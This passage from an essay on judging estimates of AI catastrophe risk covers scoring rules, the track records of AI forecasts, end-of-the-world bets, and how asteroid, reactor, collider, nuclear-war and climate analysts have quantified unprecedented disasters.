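Both rules are proper, which means that forecasters do best, on average, by stating their true credence. Suppose a forecaster's credence is 70%. If she says 70%, she expects a Brier score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% would worsen this to 0.25, and claiming certainty to 0.30.

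The two rules can still disagree about who is better. Here are two invented forecasters, Nora and Omar, on five questions.

| Question | Did it happen? | Nora | Omar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 60% | 99% |
| B | Yes | 60% | 99% |
| C | No | 40% | 1% |
| D | No | 40% | 1% |
| E | Yes | 40% | 1% |
| Average Brier score | | 0.200 | 0.196 |
| Average logarithmic score | | 0.59 | 0.93 |

Omar wins narrowly under the Brier score because he was almost exactly right four times. Nora wins easily under the logarithmic score because Omar gave only 1% to something that happened. If he had said one in a million instead, his Brier score on question E would have risen from 0.98 to 1.00, while his logarithmic score on it would have tripled, from 4.6 to 13.8. The Brier score therefore differs very little between a small probability and a tiny one, even when the event happens.

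A calibration table groups forecasts with the same stated probability to show what kind of mistake a forecaster makes, which an average score doesn't show. The table here is also invented.

| Stated probability | Number of forecasts | Events expected | Events that happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 50 | 5 | 6 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 13 |
| 70% | 40 | 28 | 25 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 38 |

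This forecaster is overconfident at 90%, since a shortfall of seven events would be very unlikely by chance. The shortfall of three at 70% could easily be bad luck. The top row gives almost no evidence about calibration, because the chance that none of the 50 events would happen is about 61% if each had a 1% chance, and almost 100% if each had a one-in-a-million chance.

Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. About 36% of the events in the table happened, so someone who said "36%" every time would have been perfectly calibrated without helping anyone tell likely events from unlikely ones.

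### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Metaculus graded its AI forecasts in 2023. On 64 yes-or-no questions, the site's community forecast had a Brier score of 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records, did better, scoring 0.182. Critics had called the community's performance "near chance", and Metaculus answered that even a perfect forecaster gets poor scores on uncertain questions. If an event has a 40% chance, someone who says 40% can expect to score 0.24. In a simulation of these 64 questions, a perfectly calibrated community did worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time.

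This is a fair defence, but it means that 64 questions are too few to distinguish a perfectly calibrated community from a somewhat worse one. The evidence from 88 questions with numerical answers, such as dates, is stronger. The community scored 0.096 on a version of the Brier score for such questions, while spreading belief evenly over the permitted answers would have scored 0.172. Metaculus warned that its AI questions range from hardware to legislation, and that a good overall record doesn't guarantee a good forecast on any one question.

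The experts in the 2022 tournament beat the superforecasters on all four AI benchmark questions. Using the probabilities that the Forecasting Research Institute reported, the experts' average logarithmic score was 1.55 and the superforecasters' was 2.60, where lower is better. The product of the four probabilities the experts gave to the actual outcomes was about 65 times the superforecasters'. This ratio is weaker evidence of skill than it would be if the questions were independent, because all four depended on how fast AI improved over the same three years. The experts may have been right about one thing rather than four. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant across all the questions with known answers.

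Experts have continued to underestimate AI. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about a benchmark of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them. The median forecast was about five years too late, but each problem changes the score by almost seven percentage points.

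A more worried group predicted benchmark results better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines the forecasts of 421 people, most of them early in their AI careers, who answered a survey around the start of 2025. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

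| What they forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
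| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels for its own models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.258, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters by, but they were the survey's closest to catastrophic risk, and the group's skill at predicting benchmarks didn't obviously carry over to them. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later, so a year of results didn't show whose timeline was better.

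The best-known AI forecast of recent years, *AI 2027*, is a story rather than a set of probabilities. Published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, it describes AI progressing from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. For example, the scenario had SWE-bench Verified scores rising from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

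The 65% depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly as predicted, and counting all 15 equally would have given an average pace of 75% or a median of 84%. The project averaged by category instead, which made its forecast look worse. It also disclosed an error in its published graph of how long a coding task AI systems can handle. Progress on that measure was at 66% of the pace on the faulty graph but 104% of the pace in the model the graph was supposed to show.

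Outsiders can check all of this because the project put so many figures in the scenario. The predictions in words, most of which the project judged to be on pace, are harder to check. One was that companies would update their models "frequently", and a reader complained that the scenario had never specified how often that was. A scoring rule can't grade the scenario as a whole, because its authors didn't attach a probability to it. A pace of 65% would count heavily against a forecaster who was 95% sure of superintelligence in 2027, but only slightly against one who gave it 20%.

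### Betting on the end of the world

A bet makes a forecaster pay for a mistake, but nobody can collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. Caplan solves this by having the optimist pay first. Caplan (2017) announces in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that he has paid Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless unaligned AI ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" by then.

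The odds look like 50%, but Yudkowsky has the use of the money for 13 years. Let *r* be the yearly interest rate after inflation and *p* the chance of doom before 2030. The two sides of the bet are worth the same when

100 × (1 + *r*)^13 = 200 × (1 − *p*)

and so

*p* = 1 − (1 + *r*)^13 / 2

| Real interest rate | Break-even chance of doom by 2030 |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
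| 5.5% | 0% |

At a real interest rate of 2%, the bet is a good deal for Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance of doom by 2030 is above 35%, and for Caplan if he thinks it is below 35%.

Even this bet is weaker evidence of their credences than it seems. If Caplan would otherwise have saved the $100, his savings would be worthless after doomsday too, so he only has to consider whether the bet pays more than saving if the world survives. He therefore regards it as primarily a bet that real interest rates will stay below 5.5%, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years. Similarly, if Yudkowsky can borrow at 2%, a loan would be a cheaper way to bet on the end of the world than taking Caplan's money, because a bank can't collect after doomsday either. Yudkowsky had another motive, which he insisted that Caplan mention. He doesn't want the world to end, and Caplan had never lost a public bet.

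Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, later accepted $250 from him on the same terms. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a much bigger bet between Colbourn and someone who puts the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million. That person gave €10,000 to PauseAI in 2024, and if Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, adjusted for inflation.

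Doubling in less than four years means a real interest rate of about 20% a year. In the discussion of the bet, Colbourn said that he could borrow only against cryptocurrency, at about 10%, and that the rate might go above 15%. Borrowing at 10% or 15% would have been cheaper than the bet. But he also cared about the bet's value as a signal, and the money went to a campaign that he hopes will prevent the catastrophe. He had good reasons to accept poor odds, so nobody can work out his p(doom) from the odds.

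These bets are even less informative about people with a moderate p(doom). With a real interest rate of 2%, the fair repayment on a $100 loan after 13 years is $131 if the chance of doom is 1%, and $144 if it is 10%. Those repayments work out to yearly interest of 2.1% and 2.8%, and a lender's ordinary worry about not being repaid could easily outweigh the difference.

### Bets that somebody can collect

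Bets about what AI will be able to do avoid the problem, because both sides expect to be around to settle them. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent skeptic of today's AI, made one in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, such as following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making a Nobel-caliber discovery. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses.

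Brundage is risking ten times as much as Marcus, so the bet is only worthwhile for him if he is more than 91% (20/22) confident that AI will succeed. Marcus only needs to be less than 91% confident, so he could take the bet even if he thought AI would probably succeed, and the two men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds. Brundage's side is also harder to win than it may seem. AI must do eight of the ten tasks, and three of them are writing Pulitzer-caliber books, writing Oscar-caliber screenplays and making Nobel-caliber discoveries, so it must do at least one of those three. Both men have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the money matters less than it appears to, and the loser gives up only the choice of charity.

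In August 2026, the academic economist Benjamin Moll made a bet with more at stake. He and Andrew Ho think American economic output per person won't grow by 15% or more in any one-year period before the end of 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others think it may. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Moll has staked $40,000 against MacAskill's $10,000, and the two sides together have staked $300,000. At odds of four to one, the bet favors MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

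The terms show how much work it takes to make a claim about AI precise. They name the official data series and measure growth from the previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. They also specify that only humans count as population, in case official statistics one day include AI systems.

Such bets test the forecasts of both skeptics and enthusiasts, but they cover only part of a p(doom). They bear on whether powerful AI will arrive, and provide little evidence about the chance of doom if it does. Someone who expects explosive growth, for example, may think it will make everyone rich.

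### Can a good record support a small probability?

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction from AI at 1%, another at one in a million, and the first has the better track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the better record is no reason to prefer the 1% estimate, because the first forecaster may be slightly better on everyday questions and still exaggerate rare risks enormously.

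They illustrate this with two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true chances of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and both forecasters know them. F always states the true chance. G does too, except that he never goes below 1%. They calculate that each forecaster would have to answer about a hundred million questions for F's record to have a 95% chance of looking better than G's under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

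The numbers are so large because G's fault affects only 1% of his questions and worsens his score very little on those, while luck affects both forecasters' scores on all the others. If the lowest forecast G will give is ε, F's average advantage under the logarithmic score is on the order of ε², while the variance of each forecaster's scores is about 0.1 whatever ε is. The number of questions needed therefore grows like 1/ε⁴, which is a hundred million when ε is 0.01. Under the Brier score the advantage is only about ε³, so the number grows like 1/ε⁶.

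Much of that luck cancels out if F and G answer the same questions, as people in a tournament do. The calculation for that case is this reference's own, not Narayanan and Kapoor's. The two forecasters differ only when the true chance *q* is below ε. If the event doesn't happen, F gains about ε − *q* over G. If it does happen, F loses ln(ε/*q*), because she had given it a lower probability. On a question with true chance *q*, her average gain is therefore about

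(ε − *q*) − *q* ln(ε/*q*)

Averaged over all questions, including the many on which F and G agree, the first part is ε²/2 and the second is ε²/4, so the mean gain per question is the difference, ε²/4. Nearly all the variance comes from the few rare events that happen. The variance is the average of *q* ln²(ε/*q*), which is also about ε²/4.

After *N* questions, F's expected lead is *N*ε²/4, and the standard deviation of the lead is √*N* × ε/2. For the expected lead to be *z* standard deviations, we need

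*N* = 4*z*²/ε²

With ε = 0.01 and *z* = 1.645, which gives F a 95% chance of being ahead, *N* is about 108,000, roughly a thousandth of a hundred million.

Only about 1,000 of those questions are about events with a true chance below 1%. An organizer could leave out the others, since F and G give the same answers to them. About five of the 1,000 or so events would happen, while G's forecasts imply ten or eleven. A thousand questions about rare events is a lot compared with the 380 questions of all kinds that the Good Judgment Project used over four years, but it is manageable. Narayanan and Kapoor overstate the difficulty when they say that a forecaster's habit of overestimating rare risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

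Gross exaggeration is easier to catch than G's mild kind. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events that really have a chance of one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen. If 1% were right, there would be only a 5% chance of that, so the record is evidence that 1% is too high. But 300 events are too few to show that one in a million is right, because even if each had a chance of one in a thousand, there would be about a 74% chance that none happened.

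All of these calculations assume that the rare events are similar enough for success in forecasting some to be evidence of skill at forecasting the others. Organizers could find a thousand questions about coups, bank failures and industrial accidents, and a forecaster who did well on them would deserve trust about the next coup. A longer record on coups wouldn't show whether she should also be trusted about extinction from AI, because the reference class problem would remain.

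## Practice elsewhere: fields that put numbers on unprecedented catastrophes

AI forecasters have no record of the event they most want to predict. Astronomers, nuclear engineers, physicists and military analysts have also estimated the chance of disasters that had happened rarely or never. Some of their estimates were later checked against new data or criticized in a hostile review, so we can see how well those held up.

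### Asteroids: from small impacts to large ones

Small rocks hit the Earth all the time, and large asteroids hardly ever do. Astronomers count the small impacts, count larger asteroids through telescopes, and find that the numbers fall fairly steadily as size goes up. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an object 10 meters wide hits once a decade and every tenfold increase in width makes impacts a hundred times rarer. An object 100 meters wide should then hit about once in 1,000 years, and one a kilometer wide about once in 100,000 years. Nobody has recorded an impact that large, but it lies on the same curve as the recorded ones and follows the same physics.

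In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) cite an expert estimate of about one in a billion per year for large asteroid impacts. They advise testing any estimate of a rare disaster by checking what it implies about smaller, more common ones. Asteroid estimates can be tested this way because anyone who gets the relationship between size and frequency wrong will also predict the wrong number of small impacts.

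Astronomers can calculate a known asteroid's chance of impact from its orbit. In December 2024 they discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4. It is between 40 and 90 meters wide, enough to devastate a local region, according to the European Space Agency's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk*. The table shows the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032, as reported by The Washington Times (2025), NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) and the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025).

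| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact |
| --- | --- |
| January | 1.2% |
| 7 February | 2.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The chance rose at first because new observations ruled out orbits that missed the Earth. If 12 of 1,000 equally likely orbits hit, the chance is 1.2%. If the next observations rule out 613 of the misses, 12 of the remaining 387 orbits hit, and the chance is 3.1%. If later observations rule out those 12 as well, the chance drops to zero. The estimate can rise and then fall this way without anyone making a mistake. The Washington Times quoted a NASA specialist who had known all along that the risk was "likely to go away". That is consistent with a 3.1% chance of impact, which means the odds were about 31 to 1 that better data would eventually clear the asteroid.

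The outcome doesn't prove that 3.1% was right. That figure was the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, so there is no set of similar forecasts whose accuracy could be measured. The evidence for it comes partly from tests of the orbital model, which astronomers carry out whenever they point a telescope at an asteroid's predicted position. ESA's estimate was also close to NASA's, peaking at 2.8%, according to CBS News.

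The asteroid's estimated impact probability changed by a factor of nearly 800 in six days, far more than Christiano's figure did from day to day, but other astronomers could check the cause of every change. The estimate was also tied to a response, since IAWN sends a notification when the chance of impact reaches 1%.

### Reactors: from parts to the whole

Nuclear engineers had no small core melts to count. In a core melt, a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, and radioactive material may escape. A 1957 government study estimated the worst damage an accident could do, but experts at the time thought it impossible to estimate the chance of one. When the engineer Norman Rasmussen later proposed calculating that chance from the failure rates of a reactor's parts, a safety official named Hanauer asked, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" The American Nuclear Society's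 *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* tells the story. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the results in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, which most people call the Rasmussen report.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a mishap, such as a broken coolant pipe, and traces what could happen next. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency cooling, and works backward to its possible causes. Engineers join the causes with "and" if all of them must occur, and with "or" if any one is enough.

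For example, suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the core melts if both emergency pumps then fail. Each pump fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, the chance of a melt is 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in 10 million a year. But if a tenth of pump failures have a cause that stops both pumps, such as a fire, both fail about one time in 1,000, and the chance of a melt is about one in a million a year, ten times higher. Engineers call this a common cause failure, and the diagram can look complete without it even when it accounts for most of the risk.

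The Rasmussen report put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year, with a stated margin of error of a factor of five. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven people, including critics and defenders of the report, to review it under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but couldn't tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. They were sure the stated margin of error was too small, though they couldn't say by how much.

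One of their examples was the chance that three neighboring control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail. A single rod failed about one time in 10,000. If the three failed independently, the chance was one in a trillion. If one in 100 single-rod failures also involved the other two, it was one in a million. Rasmussen's team took the geometric mean of the two and got one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times as much, and there was no good reason to prefer either method. "The degree of arbitrariness in this procedure boggles the mind," Lewis and colleagues wrote. They thought it better to publish only upper and lower bounds in such cases.

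Operating data implied a chance of failure four to five times the report's estimate. In 659 reactor-years, engineers had found one emergency shutdown system out of order, during a test in Germany. That is a rate of about 0.0015 a year. If such a fault goes unnoticed for two weeks on average, the chance that the system is broken when someone needs it is 0.0015 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000.

Lewis and colleagues considered subjective probabilities "necessary and appropriate", and pointed out that racetrack odds are also subjective but match the results well over the long run. However, Rasmussen's team used judgement only for single steps, mostly ones that engineers knew well, and nobody offered a subjective probability for a core melt as a whole. Lewis and colleagues worried most about steps nobody had experience with, such as the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel.

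Some in the industry thought Lewis had been too harsh. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, by a contractor, concluded that the report's estimate of average risk was most likely 12 times too high. But it also found the report's error bars too small by a factor of 13, which is consistent with Lewis. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article that compared the report with operating experience, cited a finding by the Electric Power Research Institute that the error bounds were perhaps too narrow, though not necessarily by much.

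In early 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the report's executive summary. The campaign group WISE International quotes the NRC as saying that it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable. According to an NRC history, this kind of analysis was "dead", but only for two months. In March, a small coolant leak and operator mistakes destroyed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Rasmussen report had named small leaks and operator error as major contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this finding.

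The accident is some evidence that the overall figure was too low. At one in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in 659 reactor-years is about 3%. A single accident is a weak test, though. Rasmussen's team had studied only two reactors in detail before extending the results to 98 others. The report was much more useful for identifying which accidents to worry about than for estimating the overall risk. The NRC still uses the method alongside engineers' qualitative judgement.

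### Colliders: when the argument may be wrong

Before physicists switched on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, some people feared that the particle collisions might destroy the Earth. They feared, for instance, that the collisions might create a black hole or "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert everything it touched into more of itself.

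The physicists' main reply was that similar collisions had already happened in nature. Particles from space, many with more energy than any accelerator can produce, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. One team used evidence of this kind to calculate that the risk from strange matter was below two in a billion per year of running RHIC.

Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that calculation. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk the team reported. The argument did have a flaw. After RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this and arrived at a limit of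 one in a trillion a year, so the flaw turned out to be harmless, but nobody had known that during RHIC's first five years.

A calculated risk, Ord and colleagues argue, is only the chance of disaster *if the argument is sound*. Let X be the disaster and A the argument's being sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but you think there is a one in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed and, if it is, a one in 1,000 chance of disaster. The first part of the sum is about one in a billion and the second is one in a million, so nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. The first row of the table shows this example, which comes from Ord and colleagues, and each of the other rows changes one figure.

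| Reported risk | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | About one in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | One in a million |
| One in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | One in a million | About two in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9.99% |

The second row is realistic. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists never published odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, but one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. In the table, a probability that small gives the same overall risk as one in a billion. The smaller figure gives a listener no more information unless the argument behind it is almost impossibly reliable.

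Ord and colleagues argue that one in 1,000 is a reasonable chance of a flaw. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if they all checked their papers as carefully as the top journals do. Physicists also make serious mistakes, even when the stakes are high. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield 4–8 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

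The formula's weak point is the risk of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, which Ord and colleagues admit is the hardest part to estimate. The third row shows how much the result depends on it. A safety argument can contain a mistake without the world being in any danger, and someone who thinks black holes are harmless for several other reasons will put this risk far below one in 1,000. Ord and colleagues replied that nobody had justified such a low figure for the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the collider, and its safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They wanted a wider group of experts to examine this before the LHC started. It has since run for years without incident, but that would be expected whether the risk was one in a million or 10⁻⁴⁰.

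A conclusion is safer when several independent arguments support it. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano argued that black holes made by the LHC would evaporate. They added that any that didn't evaporate would probably keep an electric charge, in which case stars would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. They argued that the survival of very dense stars rules out the remaining dangerous cases. They gave no probability, but concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

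For AI, the formula poses the greatest challenge to extremely low estimates. Some superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI far below one in a million. If such a person allows a 1% chance that their reasons are mistaken, and a 1% chance of extinction in that case, their overall estimate can't be below one in 10,000. Ord and colleagues note that the same correction lowers extremely high estimates. Someone who is 99% sure of doom, but sees a 10% chance that their argument fails and would put the risk at 20% if it did, should give an overall estimate of about 91%.

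### Nuclear war: mostly judgement

Nuclear war has happened once, in 1945, when only one country had the bomb. *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras, 2019) collects estimates of the chance of nuclear war and nuclear terrorism.

| Who | Event | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John F. Kennedy, 1962 | The Cuban missile crisis leads to war | 33–50% |
| McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, 1988 | The same | Up to 1% |
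| Martin Hellman, 2008 | A similar crisis leads to the use of nuclear weapons | 0.2–1% a year |
| Graham Allison and William Perry, 2004 | Terrorists detonate a nuclear bomb within a decade | 50% |
| David Albright, 2005 | The same | 1% |
| Richard Garwin, 2007 | Nuclear terrorism against an American or European city | 20% a year |

Kennedy and Bundy lived through the same crisis in the same government, but their estimates differ by a factor of at least 33. The outcome doesn't show who was right. Scouras points out that historians have since learned about a Soviet submarine that came close to firing a nuclear torpedo. He adds that we can't tell whether this news would have changed either man's estimate, since both may already have allowed for such incidents.

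Hellman's yearly range comes to between 10% and 40% over 50 years, if the yearly chance stays the same. Garwin's figure implies about an 89% chance of such an attack within a decade. None had happened by 2017, which is evidence against his estimate, though not decisive. It is weaker evidence against Allison and Perry, who had given even odds.

In a larger exercise in 2005, the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. The 79 answers ran from 0% to 100%, and only 18 fell in the most common range, 1–9%. Scouras criticizes the survey for leaving out the experts' reasons and assumptions and for doing nothing to control bias. He also considers the individual estimates questionable, because they differ so widely and rest either on intuition or on simple, "perhaps simplistic", analysis. He noticed that people tend to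 choose either 1% or 50%, which suggests that they can't make fine distinctions here by intuition.

Hellman had called on scientific institutions to estimate how often nuclear deterrence would fail. According to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, his proposal eventually led Congress to order a study. The study, published as the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), gives no estimate. It says that there is little direct evidence for the probability of nuclear war or nuclear terrorism, and that analysts often have only experts' opinions to go on. It also expresses doubt that an overall figure would be of much use to policymakers. It describes risk analysis as more useful for narrower questions, such as how likely a detector at a border crossing is to notice a given level of radiation, or which of two threats is greater.

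Lewis's group had reached much the same conclusion about reactors 45 years earlier, although the National Academies had far less data.

### The climate panel's two scales

The IPCC has written rules about when scientists may state a probability. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) give authors two scales. The likelihood scale runs from "exceptionally unlikely" (0–1%) to "virtually certain" (99–100%). Budescu's experiments found that readers often misjudge these terms. The confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" without numbers, and depends on how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn against reading it as a probability.

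How much the authors know determines which scale they should use.

| What the authors can determine | What they should report |
| --- | --- |
| Very little, because they poorly understand the processes or can't measure them | The amount of evidence and agreement, in words, with no confidence level |
| Whether something will rise or fall, or its order of magnitude | A confidence level, if possible |
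| A range | A probability for the range, if possible; otherwise only a confidence level |
| The probability of an event | A likelihood, for which confidence should be "high" or "very high" |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, under the same condition |

IPCC authors can state a likelihood without mentioning confidence, because readers can assume that it is high. Readers therefore learn something about the evidence, as well as the odds, from the word "likely" alone. People who state a p(doom) have no such convention.

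Under these rules, the chance of an AI catastrophe would probably belong in the top row. An IPCC author would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and give no number. The author couldn't default to 50% either, because Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

The rules still allow judgement. Authors may base a likelihood on expert opinion, and a distribution on a formal survey of experts. For claims like "if this happens, that will follow", Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest rating the "if" separately. They also ask authors to describe unlikely outcomes with severe consequences, using numbers where possible and words otherwise. An academic who hedges about AI and says nothing about the worst outcomes would be ignoring that advice.

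### What AI risk has in common with these cases

The table compares what analysts in each field had to work with.

| | Observed frequencies | Physical model | Data on parts | Role of judgement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asteroid impact | Many small impacts | Well tested | Not needed | Small |
| Reactor core melt (1975) | None in a commercial reactor | For some steps | Good for some parts, thin for others | Fills gaps between the data |
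| Collider disaster | Natural collisions in space | Strong, but with untested parts | Not relevant | Whether the argument is sound |
| Nuclear war | One war and several close calls | Only for the weapons' effects | Little | Nearly everything |
| AI catastrophe | None | None | Tests of existing systems | Nearly everything |

AI risk most resembles nuclear war, but historians can study real nuclear crises, and AI risk has no equivalent. Researchers can test current AI systems, which gives them data on parts of the problem. But Lewis and colleagues asked whether failure rates from ordinary industry would still hold under the extreme conditions of a reactor accident, and extrapolating from today's AI systems to far more capable ones raises a harder version of that question. Robins and Bates broke p(doom) into steps, which makes their estimate look like an event tree. However, Rasmussen's team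 had measured failure rates for some branches of its tree, and reviewers still found its margin of error too small.

Estimates of p(doom) fall short of the standard in other fields. NASA's figure came from a tested model, and the IPCC wouldn't attach a likelihood to evidence this thin. Where specialists published overall figures based mainly on judgement, as with nuclear war, the figures ranged from almost zero to near certainty and reviewers didn't trust them.

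But one can also conclude that academics accept numbers based on judgement when somebody has to make a decision. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues this using the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after engineers had warned against the launch. The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning either. Risk managers commonly have to use imprecise and disputed probabilities from experts' qualitative assessments, and they have no alternative when doing nothing is itself one of the options. On this view, AI differs from engineering only in degree.

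People estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe have much less experience to draw on, though. The *Challenger* engineers were judging a machine they had worked on, and racetrack odds are reliable because bettors have seen thousands of races. Lewis and colleagues defended judgement based on such experience, and asked for extra caution where there was none. Their review is therefore a good precedent for asking AI experts about single steps they know well, such as how often a safety test misses a known fault, but a poor one for combining their answers into an overall p(doom).

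When data were too thin for a single figure, Lewis and colleagues wanted analysts to give bounds and explain how they had reached them, so their work isn't a precedent for giving no estimate. They added that bounds are useless if they are too wide, and dismissed the one-in-a-trillion estimate for the control rods as absurdly low. A range for the probability of AI catastrophe that runs from one in a billion to near certainty would be too wide to be useful.

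## Interviews and internal debate: who actually follows each norm

Few people have observed or interviewed both safety researchers and academics to see whether the former state probabilities and the latter hedge. Their findings fit that pattern only loosely. Some of the sharpest criticism of p(doom) comes from within the safety community.

### Watching the safety community

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied four activities through which people in AI safety develop and spread ideas: web forums and career advising, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They conclude that people interested in effective altruism, the long-term future and extinction risk have merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026),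 which proposes a code of practice for the field, classes the study as an ethnography and highlights its point that the community relies heavily on trust and reputation. That reliance matters for p(doom) because, when someone gives a figure without a method, listeners have little besides the speaker's reputation to judge it by.

Ahmed and colleagues count forecasting among the activities that hold the community together. On that view, newcomers who learn to exchange probability estimates are both learning a skill and joining a group. This may help explain why p(doom) caught on among people who had never agreed on what doom meant. Forecasting's social role isn't evidence that the figures are wrong, since astronomers also teach their students to talk in probabilities.

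The study has no comparison group, so it can't be used to test the contrast between the two norms. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community and mostly left out others, such as researchers on AI ethics. Machine learning professors might also exchange probabilities in casual conversation, and this study would not have detected it.

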